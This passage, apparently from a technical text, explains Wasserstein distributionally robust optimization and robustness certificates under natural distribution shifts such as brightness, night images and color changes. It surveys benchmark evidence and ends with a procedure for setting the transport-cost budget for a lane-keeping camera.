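### The shape of the worst case

With squared distance as the cost and a smooth loss, the best penalized attack moves an input x to a point x̂ where the pull of the penalty balances the loss gradient:

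x̂ − x = ∇ℓ(x̂)/(2γ)

Each input keeps its label and moves in the direction in which the loss rises most steeply at its end point.

If the loss only counts errors, the adversary first moves the inputs closest to being misclassified and leaves the rest unchanged. In the earlier example with four groups of images and a budget of 0.1, it moved only 7% of the images.

Different models can have different worst-case distributions in the same ball. Suppose two models have linear losses with a slope of 2, one depending only on the first input coordinate and the other only on the second. At γ = 10, the worst-case distribution for the first model moves every input by 0.1 along the first coordinate. This raises the first model's loss by 0.2 and leaves the second model's loss unchanged. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compute worst-case distributions for one fixed model at a time, and suggest using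 them for stress tests.

A worst-case distribution also moves each example in a direction that depends on its label. Suppose a classifier assigns positive numbers to class A and negative numbers to class B, and half the examples are A's at 1 and half are B's at −1. An adversary that can move examples an average distance of 1.2 can push both classes across zero and make every prediction wrong. A lighting change that adds 1.2 to every input is just as large in Wasserstein distance, but it causes errors only in class B, for an error rate of 50%.

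### What natural shifts do

A natural shift usually has one cause that affects many inputs together. Fog, for example, lowers the contrast of every image taken in it, including images the model is far from getting wrong. The cause normally doesn't depend on the model, although a controller can change how often each state occurs, as in the previous section.

Other natural shifts change how often cases occur or introduce objects absent from the training data. Some change the correct output for a given input. If a mechanic remounts a car's camera 10 centimeters to the left, an image that used to mean the car was centered in its lane now means it is off-center.

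*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* splits a drop in performance into parts due to three causes: an increase in hard cases that were already common in training, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and poor performance on cases that were rare or unseen in training. In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong applies this method to employment prediction. When the training data contain only people aged 25 or younger and the target is the general population, the method attributes the drop to new examples, such as older people.

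The distinction also affects what a robust method should achieve. In *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026) distinguish regime shift, such as a new region or season, from stress shift, where the user deliberately seeks adverse scenarios. For stress tests, they ask for distributions that are "adverse but plausible" rather than arbitrary worst cases. A Wasserstein ball limits how far the data move but imposes no other plausibility requirement.

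### Brightness and night images

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 0.1 to all of them, and ignoring values that would exceed 1, moves the image by a Euclidean distance of

0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 38.8

If every image in a data set becomes brighter by this amount, the Wasserstein distance is also 38.8. No other pairing of old and new images can lower it, because the average image has moved that far.

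People would hardly notice such a change in brightness, and it is often harmless to a classifier, but it is much larger than the radii used in attacks. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) attacked ImageNet models at Euclidean radii of 0.1 and 0.5, and the brightness change is 78 times the larger radius. They also ran attacks that changed each value by at most 0.5/255 or 2/255, and the brightness change is about 13 times the larger limit.

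A large perturbation can be harmless because, in high dimensions, most directions are almost perpendicular to the loss gradient. Here, a random perturbation of size 38.8 typically changes a linear loss only about as much as an attack of size 0.1.

A certificate with a radius of 0.5 covers the brightness change only if the change affects few images. At order 1, it covers a brightness increase of 0.1 in up to 1.3% of the images. With squared distance, it covers the same increase in about one image in 6,000.

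Changes in proportions can produce just as large a Wasserstein distance. Suppose the share of night images rises from 10% to 50%, while the day images and the night images each look the same as before. Then 40% of the data has to move from day to night, so the order-1 distance is 0.4 times the distance between day and night images. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that this distance grows in proportion to the share mixed in. The squared order-2 distance is at most 0.4 times the squared order-2 distance between day and night images.

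If night images are darker by 0.3 in every value, day and night are 0.3 × 388 = 116.4 apart, and the change in proportions has a distance of 46.6. A radius of 0.5 would cover an increase from 10% to only about 10.4%. Even that small increase is covered only if every label is equally common by day and by night. If pedestrians are rarer at night, the mix of labels changes too, and the distance is infinite.

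A change in the proportion of day and night images is easy to handle without a Wasserstein ball. If a perception system's error rate is 2% by day and 20% at night, increasing the share of night images from 10% to 50% raises the overall error rate from 3.8% to 11%. Anyone with separate test results for day and night can calculate this.

Enlarging the ball until it contains the brightness change doesn't work. Suppose unrelated images typically differ by 0.3 in each value, which puts them about 116.4 apart. With an order-1 radius of 38.8, the adversary could replace a third of the images with images of another class and keep the old labels. Even a perfect classifier would have a worst-case error rate of at least 33%. With squared distance, the minimum is 11%. In practice both rates would be higher, because an image is usually much closer to the nearest misclassified input than to an image of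 another class.

### Natural shifts that a small ball covers

The certificate applies to any natural shift inside the Wasserstein ball, even one that looks nothing like the worst case. The actual loss under such a shift will often be well below the bound.

Small changes in sensor noise can fall inside the ball. Suppose the old camera adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 gray levels (out of 255), and a new camera adds 2.2. Scaling up the noise already in each old image by 10% produces the new distribution. This changes pixel values by only 0.2 gray levels (root mean square), which gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.30. Adding fresh noise to the old images until they reach the same noise level would move them a distance of 1.4, so a comparison made that way could wrongly place this shift outside the ball.

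The table compares several changes with a radius of 0.5 for images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Change | Distance | Inside the ball? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise rises from 2 to 2.2 gray levels | 0.30 | Yes |
| Slight blur changes 1% of the values by 0.01 | 0.39 | Yes |
| Every value rises by one gray level | 1.52 | No |
| Every value rises by 0.1 | 38.8 | No |
| Night images rise from 10% to 50% | 46.6 | No |

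These distances depend on image size. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so raising each by one gray level moves the image by 0.22, which keeps it inside the ball.

A shift outside the ball may be harmless, but the certificate doesn't cover it, so the brightness change has to be tested separately.

Whether robust training improves accuracy under natural shift is an empirical question, separate from whether a bound holds for a given model. A robust model can satisfy its certificate and still do worse than an ordinary model on the shifted data.

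### Robust image classifiers under natural shift

Taori and colleagues ran the best-known early test of this, evaluating 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Of these models, 86 used a robustness intervention, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation, and 30 were trained on substantially more data. The natural shifts included a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, household objects in unusual scenes, and neighboring video frames.

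Models with higher ordinary accuracy also tend to do better on shifted data, so the study fits a trend to the standard models and defines effective robustness as a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy the trend predicts. Relative robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted data with an intervention minus its accuracy on the same data without it. A useful intervention should improve both.

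Taori and colleagues found little or no transfer from robustness on artificial shifts to robustness on natural ones. On the newly collected ImageNet test set, standard models followed the trend almost perfectly, and most interventions did not raise a model above it. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data. Three of the most accurate models trained this way gained between 1.1 and 2.1 percentage points of effective robustness, although another model trained on 300 million images gained none.

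Adversarial training did help in one respect on the video frames. Each test used the frame on which the model did worst within a neighborhood of 20 frames, so it resembled a small pointwise attack restricted to real images.

| Video data set | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | +6.7 points | −8.5 points |
| YTBB-Robust | +4.9 points | −0.7 points |

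These are averages for adversarially trained models, with relative robustness measured on ResNet-50 networks. The models did better than expected from their ordinary accuracy, but adversarial training had lowered that accuracy so much that they still did worse than models trained without it.

*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* shows the same pattern for Wasserstein training on CIFAR-10. From the original test set to CIFAR-10.1, accuracy fell by 6.0 points for the ERM model and by 8.9 to 9.8 points for the four robust models. Some of the extra drop may reflect the robust models' lower accuracy on the original test set, which the effective-robustness measure would correct for. On simulated corruptions, all four robust models lost less accuracy than the ERM model.

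The robustness of more recent architectures also varies with the type of shift. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers on images that change gradually, for example by taking on an increasingly cartoon-like style. VMamba, a network that processes an image as a sequence, did better overall than transformers and convolutional networks with comparable ImageNet accuracy. But the gaps between models, and the points at which they began to fail, varied with the shift. Larger models were more robust, partly because they were more accurate to begin with.

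*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) finds that research on defenses for large pretrained vision models concentrates on attacks of limited size and gives too little attention to natural variation. It also warns that adversarial training can weaken the zero-shot performance of vision-language models. There seem to be no large tests of Wasserstein training on large pretrained vision models under natural shift.

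### How robustness can increase reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training can make a model worse under one kind of natural shift. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) studies linear regression with core features, which determine the outcome, and spurious features, which are only correlated with it. In a photograph of a cow, its shape is a core feature and the grass behind it is a spurious one.

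As in the earlier regression examples, an attack of size ε can raise the absolute error of a linear model by ε‖β‖, where the norm depends on how one measures the attack. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature are always equal in the training data. A model then predicts equally well there with a weight of 1 on the core feature or ½ on each.

| Limit on the attack | Core feature only | Weight split equally |
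|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes (ℓ₁) | ε | 0.50ε |
| Euclidean distance (ℓ₂) | ε | 0.71ε |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | ε | ε |

The entries show how much the attack can raise the error. Under the first two limits, using the spurious feature makes the model harder to attack, because the adversary has to divide its budget between the two features. Under the third, the adversary can change both features by the full ε, so splitting the weight between them has no benefit.

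The result in the third case changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its scale is three times that of the core feature, it needs a weight of only 1/6 to make the same contribution, and the attack can raise the error by (1/2 + 1/6)ε ≈ 0.67ε. This matches Moayeri and colleagues' finding that, in their model, adversarial training with ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ limits increases reliance on spurious features, while training with an ℓ∞ limit does so only when the spurious features have the larger scale.

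The same mechanism applies to Wasserstein robustness, because the order-2 worst case in linear regression is (√M + δ‖β‖)², where M is the mean squared error. With Euclidean distance, M = 0.01, and δ = 0.1, the worst-case loss is 0.040 for the model that uses only the core feature and 0.029 for the model with split weights, so the second has the better certificate.

If the correlation breaks and both features vary independently, each with a variance of 1, the first model's loss remains 0.01, but the second model's rises to 0.51. The certificate is still correct, so a loss above its bound of 0.029 means that this shift must lie outside the ball.

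Moayeri and colleagues also tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks. These models relied more on backgrounds than ordinarily trained models, and the effect was stronger when training limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation than when it limited the largest pixel change. When the training data contained a spurious correlation that also held in the test data, accuracy under attack improved. High accuracy under attack can therefore come partly from a background cue that will disappear in a new place.

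### Evidence from tabular data

The largest comparisons of robust methods under natural shift use tabular data, such as census records. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 45 methods on 172 pairs of training and target distributions from eight data sets, for a total of 90,000 configurations. The robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and how the researchers tuned it mattered more than the shape or radius of the set of distributions.

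Their explanation is that the most common shifts changed the relation between inputs and outcomes, while most robustness research concerns changes in the inputs alone. In Namkoong's summary of an earlier version, a changed relation was the main cause in 80% of the 169 pairs where performance dropped significantly. For example, an income model trained on California data did poorly in Puerto Rico because the data did not include language, which affects earnings differently in the two places. Adding language to the data improved performance there.

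Namkoong also found that even a logistic regression trained on the original California data had low accuracy on the worst-case distribution derived from California, and concluded that this distribution does not match real targets. In another test, decision-tree models trained on the worst case from a Kullback–Leibler ball performed better in the worst of 50 target states but considerably worse across the states overall. Because a Kullback–Leibler ball only reweights examples, this result is indirect evidence about Wasserstein robustness.

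In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 22 algorithms, including Wasserstein DRO, on 7,650 shifts between US states. They converted each row of a table into text, used a language model to turn the text into numerical features, and trained a small network on these features. They then trained the network further on just 32 labeled examples from the target state. Among cases where the best method led by more than one percentage point, this network was the best in 86%, 86% and 56% on the three data sets. A few examples from the new environment therefore often helped more than protection against unknown shifts.

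Changed labels probably matter less for image classification. Zeng and colleagues point out that people label images consistently, so most shifts in computer vision affect the inputs. A perception system that estimates position is more vulnerable to changed labels, as the remounted camera shows.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 tasks and found that none consistently beat the ordinary baselines. Robust methods could narrow the gap between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data, but doing so lowered accuracy on the original data. Original accuracy and the change in label proportions together explained 99% of the variation in shifted accuracy. A Wasserstein certificate that keeps labels fixed would not cover these changes in label proportions.

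*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (October 2026) reports average and worst-group scores over five data sets and finds a similar trade-off. The comparison includes XGBoost, which is an ensemble of decision trees, and three DRO methods that reweight examples without knowing which group they belong to.

| Method | Average score | Worst-group score |
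|---|---|---|
| Neural network with ERM | 72.14 | 44.67 |
| XGBoost | 72.88 | 46.03 |
| Conditional value-at-risk DRO | 69.10 | 45.62 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 70.00 | 47.82 |
| Kullback–Leibler DRO | 69.03 | 43.22 |

Chi-squared DRO gained about three points over the ERM network on the worst group and lost about two on average. Kullback–Leibler DRO was worse on both measures.

### When robust training does help

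Li, Mao and colleagues describe the trade-off mathematically for the order-1 Wasserstein distance. Let d be this distance between the training and target distributions, and suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. Their bound on the extra loss of ERM in the target environment contains the term L·d. For DRO with radius r, this term becomes L·(d − r) if the target lies outside the ball and zero if it lies inside. With L = 2 and d = 0.5, the term is 1.0 for ERM, 0.4 for DRO with a radius of 0.3, and zero for DRO with a radius of 0.5 or more. But the DRO bound also contains a penalty that grows with the radius.

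Whether the trade-off helps depends on the direction of the shift. Li, Mao and colleagues simulate a seller who stocks two products, where running out of the second is more expensive. They restrict the ball to shifts in average demand, because an unrestricted order-1 ball would lead to the same stocking decisions as ERM. The robust seller stocks more of the second product, which helps if demand for that product rises but can hurt if demand rises mainly for the first. Across 500 random directions, the gains from DRO were larger than the losses because shortages of the second product were so expensive. The researchers note that real shifts often do not align with the worst-case direction.

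Some experiments do favor Wasserstein training. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) reports that Wasserstein DRO improved results on shifted data by 24.0%, compared with 36.1% for Kullback–Leibler DRO. The paper suggests that Wasserstein DRO gained less because its inner problem is solved only approximately and because the Wasserstein ball allows overly extreme distributions. The paper's own method, which uses a generative model to keep the adversarial distributions realistic, did better than both.

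The case for robustness is stronger when using the model changes the data, for instance because applicants change their behavior to get a favorable decision. In simulations from *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, ERM was more accurate than Wasserstein DRO when people did not react to the model, but less accurate at every strength of reaction tested.

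## Choosing a cost and a budget that match the expected shift

A small ball in pixel distance leaves out many natural shifts a camera will meet. An engineer can enlarge the budget, but that also admits many distributions that nobody expects. The alternative is to choose a transport cost that is small for the expected shift. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves a 224-by-224 image by 38.8 in Euclidean distance, but by only 0.1 if the cost measures the change in brightness.

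In *Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017) noted that earlier work had taken the cost as given, and they proposed learning it from data.

### Distance in the network's own features

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, measure distance between inputs using g(x), the output of the network's last hidden layer. The cost of turning x into x′ is ½‖g(x′) − g(x)‖², and the cost of changing the label is infinite. A gray digit and the same digit in color can then be close, even though most of their pixels differ.

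Training alternates between a fixed number of ordinary training steps and an attack phase, in which gradient ascent on the images raises the loss minus γ times the feature cost. The method adds the attacked images to the training set with their original labels. Unlike WRM, which uses each attacked image for one update, it keeps them all, so a later round can attack an image that an earlier round changed. Because the size of the future shift is unknown, Volpi and colleagues also train an ensemble with seven values of γ and use the most confident model for each test image.

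The first experiment used 10,000 MNIST digits for training and four other collections for testing. The table gives accuracy for single models after four rounds of attacks with γ = 1.

| Test set | ERM | Feature-distance training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 28.3% | 33.5% |
| MNIST-M (digits on photographic backgrounds) | 54.8% | 58.4% |
| SYN (computer-generated digits) | 40.6% | 44.1% |
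| USPS (scanned postal digits) | 78.9% | 76.8% |

Volpi and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on USPS to its similarity to MNIST, since worst-case training explores images further from MNIST. On the less similar datasets, feature distance also worked better than pixel distance. Changing the penalty γ had little effect, however. Accuracy on SVHN after four rounds was 32.8% at γ = 10⁻⁶ and 34.0% at γ = 10⁴, so the gains are hard to attribute to a Wasserstein ball of any particular size.

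The second experiment used SYNTHIA, a set of computer-rendered street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their union, averaged over classes. Each network was trained on one place in one condition, such as a highway at night, and tested on two other places in five conditions each. Networks trained on highway scenes beat ERM in all 50 comparisons. When the highway scenes were at night, the mean score on a New York-like city rose from 11.7% to 20.5%. But networks trained on that city in spring lost nine of their ten comparisons, and their mean score on highways fell from 15.8% to 13.5%.

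A certificate based on this cost has a weakness, because the distance measure changes with the model. Suppose we multiply all the features by 10 and divide the final layer's weights by 10. Every prediction stays the same, but every squared distance grows a hundredfold, so a shift with a transport cost of 0.02 now has a cost of 2. Training can lower the penalized objective by rescaling the features like this, without making any prediction more robust. The same budget therefore allows different shifts for different networks, and engineers have to measure the shift again after each retraining.

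Once the weights are frozen, however, feature distance is a legitimate cost, and it also makes the inner maximization easier. Volpi and colleagues show that the curvature of cross-entropy in the features has an upper bound that depends only on the final layer's weights. If γ exceeds this bound, the penalized loss has a single peak in feature space, even for a ReLU network. There may be no real image with the features at that peak, but this can only make the surrogate too high, so the certificate remains valid. Volpi and colleagues report accuracies but do not compute such a certificate.

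### Distance in the parameters of a transformation

A distance that does not depend on the network avoids this problem. *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023) defines the distance between two images as how strongly a chosen transformation, such as a change of color, must act to turn one into the other. If no setting of the transformation does so, the distance is infinite.

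For color, the setting is a vector θ of three numbers. The transformation multiplies the red, green and blue channels by 2 to the power of the corresponding number, then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. The distance between two images is the length of the shortest θ that turns one into the other. Because of the rescaling, only changes in the channels relative to each other matter. Doubling red alone gives a distance of √(2/3) ≈ 0.82 rather than 1, because θ = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) produces the same image as θ = (1, 0, 0).

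The certificate uses randomized smoothing, so the network itself need not be smooth. Before each prediction, the system applies a random transformation to the image. The bound then follows in four steps:

1. Take two images at distance d. If each component of the random θ is normal with standard deviation σ, the total variation between their randomized versions is at most ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This step requires that applying θ₁ and then θ₂ is the same as applying θ₁ + θ₂, which holds for color changes.
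2. If the two images have the same label, the probability of a correct prediction differs between them by at most ψ(d), because total variation limits the difference for every event.
3. If the shifted distribution is within an order-1 Wasserstein distance ε, some coupling pairs old and new images with equal labels at an average distance of at most ε. The two accuracies therefore differ by at most the average of ψ(d) over these pairs.
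4. ψ is concave and increasing, so this average is at most ψ(ε).

The accuracy after the shift is therefore at least the original accuracy of the randomized system minus ψ(ε). For a shift of size 1, this subtracts 4 percentage points if σ = 10 and 47 points if σ = 0.8. More noise gives a better bound but makes the images harder to classify.

Some kinds of randomization remove the subtraction. If the system keeps one color channel at random, rescales it and sets the other two to zero, all color-shifted versions of an image give the same result. A uniformly random rotation of the hue does the same for hue shifts. On CIFAR-10, *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, the 2022 version of the paper, reports certified accuracies of 87.1% for color shifts and 87.9% for hue shifts, regardless of the size of the shift.

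Computing a certificate with a stated confidence of 99.9% from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds. CIFAR-10 contains only 60,000 images, so the samples must reuse some of them. The safer interpretation is therefore that the stated confidence applies to the available images, not to new photographs.

The same theorem works for pixel distance if the system adds Gaussian noise to every pixel. But to cover the brightness change of 38.8 at a loss of 4 points, the noise would need a standard deviation of almost 390, when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

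A weakness of the transformation cost is that it places any change outside the transformation infinitely far away, so even a pure color change followed by slight sensor noise falls outside every ball. Kumar and colleagues certify robustness to shifts in color, hue, brightness and saturation, and the 2022 version of their paper leaves weather to future work.

### Why sampling error gives the wrong budget

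A common way to set the budget is to make the ball just large enough to contain the distribution that produced the sample. For N large enough, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give the radius

ε_N = (log(c₁/β)/(c₂N))^(1/max(m, 2))

Here m is the dimension of the data, c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on m and the tails of the distribution, and β is the accepted probability that the ball does not contain the distribution. The ball is then a confidence set for the distribution, like a confidence interval around an estimated mean. The case m = 2 needs a slightly different formula.

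For a fixed β, this radius shrinks to zero as N grows. The difference between sunny training images and foggy ones in deployment does not shrink however many sunny images one collects, so with this formula each additional sunny image reduces the protection against fog. Li, Mao and colleagues make the general point that DRO with a vanishing radius protects against overfitting, not against shifts of a fixed size. The held-out certificate accounts for sampling error in a separate term, so its whole budget is available for the shift.

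A model could also predict the radius from features of the data set. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that if the learned radius is at least the true distance with probability 1 − β, the guarantee based on it holds with that probability. A learned radius therefore still needs to be checked against real distances.

In control, the shift can depend on the controller being designed. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis* (2024) therefore lets the center and radius of the Wasserstein ball depend on the closed-loop response, so that the ball contains the true distribution whichever controller the optimization selects.

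### What a larger radius gains and costs

In full, the bound by Li, Mao and colleagues from the previous section limits the excess loss of a DRO model, which is its average loss in the target environment minus the lowest loss any model could reach there. As before, d is the order-1 distance between the environments, r the radius and L the loss's largest rate of change. With high probability, the excess loss is at most

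L·max(0, d − r) + Λ(r) + (J_S − J_T) + statistical error

The first term covers the part of the shift outside the ball. The regularization penalty Λ(r) is the worst-case loss over the ball minus the ordinary loss, both for the model that is best in the source environment. J_S and J_T are the lowest losses that any model can reach in the source and target environments, so training cannot change their difference. The statistical error shrinks like 1/√n.

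The bound is lowest at r = d. The penalty Λ(r) grows by at most L per unit of radius, so the sum of the first two terms cannot rise while r is below d. Beyond d, only the penalty is left. The table adds a penalty of 0.5r to the earlier example with L = 2 and d = 0.5.

| Radius r | Uncovered shift | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
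| 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The gain depends on the best source model being less sensitive than L allows. Li, Mao and colleagues give an example where this condition fails. All the data lie at z = 1, and the loss is |1 − xz| for a decision x between 0 and 1. For any radius below 1, DRO makes the same decision as ERM, and the penalty rises by as much as the first term falls.

### When only the size or the direction is known

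Robust satisficing does not require a radius. The user sets an acceptable loss τ, and the method looks for the model with the smallest k such that

average loss under P ≤ τ + k × (distance from the sample to P), for every distribution P

In dual terms, this is the smallest penalty k at which the average surrogate is at most τ. Any certificate computed at a fixed γ therefore has the same form, with the average surrogate as τ and γ as k. An engineer who does not know the size of the shift can report this whole line instead of its value at one budget.

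For satisficing, the first two terms of the target-environment bound become k·d and the amount by which τ exceeds the lowest loss on the sample. Li, Mao and colleagues compare the two methods given the same partial information. If the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, setting r = d removes the first term of the DRO bound. The satisficing bound still contains k·d, and the two methods' penalties are equal up to statistical error. For the seller of two products from the previous section, satisficing did worse overall than both DRO and ERM.

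Satisficing can have a better bound than DRO if the direction of the shift is known but its size is badly underestimated. The first term of its bound is smaller when the assumed distance is at most 1 − k/L times the true one. With L = 2 and k = 1, that means at most half the true distance. In a simulation of ten stores whose demand rises, satisficing was cheaper than DRO when the assumed rise was much too small. When the assumed rise was too large and early stock was cheap, DRO ordered far too much and cost more than both satisficing and ERM.

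These theorems compare upper bounds, so the method with the smaller bound may not have the smaller loss. They still give a reason to measure the shift before choosing a radius.

### A procedure for setting the budget

1. Name each expected shift and how often it will occur, for example sunset light in 40% of images.
2. Collect images from both conditions. Paired images show the same scene in the same state, for instance from two cameras on one mount or from a simulator. Unpaired images come from separate trips.
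3. Estimate the transport cost of each shift under each candidate cost, and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Compare the result with the certificate's achieved robustness. If the shift costs more, compute a new certificate at a lower penalty and check whether the guaranteed error rate is still acceptable.
5. Report every shift that still exceeds the budget as uncovered, and test it directly.

With paired images, the average cost over the pairs is enough, because apart from sampling error it is never below the transport cost.

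Unpaired images are much harder to use. The lowest-cost matching between two samples of photographs can have a large cost even if both come from the same distribution, because no photograph has a near copy in the other sample. If changing the vehicle's position has infinite cost, images from separate trips can't be matched unless they show exactly the same positions.

Unpaired data can still prove that a shift exceeds the budget. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, which Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use, the order-1 distance is at least the change in the average of any function whose slope never exceeds 1. One such function is the sum of all pixel values divided by the square root of their number. When every pixel value rises by 0.1, the average of this function rises by 38.8, so any pixel budget below 38.8 is too small.

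The data used to choose the cost should be separate from the held-out data used for the certificate. Otherwise, choosing among several costs requires the same statistical correction as choosing among several penalties.

### A worked case

Suppose a lane-keeping camera must produce an allowed output for at least 90% of images. One certificate uses pixel distance and guarantees this up to an average distance of 0.5. Another uses color distance with σ = 2, and the randomized system has a conformance of at least 95% before any shift. Conformance can therefore drop by 5 percentage points, and ψ(ε) = 0.05 at ε = 0.25, so the second certificate's budget is 0.25.

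The engineers collect 200 pairs of images for each shift. Each image is 224 by 224 pixels, with a root mean square value of 0.5 in each channel. At sunset, the blue channel falls to a quarter of its usual strength, a color distance of 1.63.

| Shift | Pixel distance | Color distance | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly noisier sensor | 0.30 | infinite | Pixel certificate |
| Red channel 20% brighter | 22 | 0.21 | Color certificate |
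| New camera with both changes | 22 | infinite | Neither |
| Sunset light in 40% of images | 34 | 0.65 | Neither |
| Fog | 60 | infinite | Neither |

The existing certificates cover the new camera's two changes separately but not together. Covering both at once would require a certificate computed for a cost that allows a color change combined with a small pixel change.

For sunset, the estimated distance is 0.65, with an approximate 95% upper limit of 0.75 after allowing for sampling error. Increasing σ to 6 would raise the color budget to 0.75, just enough to cover that limit, if the randomized system still had 95% conformance with that much noise. The 90% guarantee would then hold on average over all images. For a trip entirely at sunset, the average distance is 1.63, so the guarantee would drop to 84%, even if the original conformance on those scenes were also 95%.

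### Fitted and generic costs

A cost fitted to a named shift can cover large changes of that kind with a small budget, as the color certificate does, but it gives no guarantee for any other shift. Pixel distance covers every sufficiently small change, whatever its cause, including changes nobody anticipated. However, the guarantee must then also hold for the most damaging change of each size, which keeps the budget far too small to cover sunset or fog.

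Engineers who can collect images of a shift can measure the error rate on them directly. In the sunset case, such a test measures performance for one mix of colors, whereas a fitted certificate covers every mix with the same average color distance, including one in which the strongest color casts fall on the images that are hardest for the network. That coverage is useful when the form of the shift is known but its strength varies from image to image. For fog, which has no certified transformation here, a direct test gives better evidence than a pixel certificate whose ball doesn't contain the shift.
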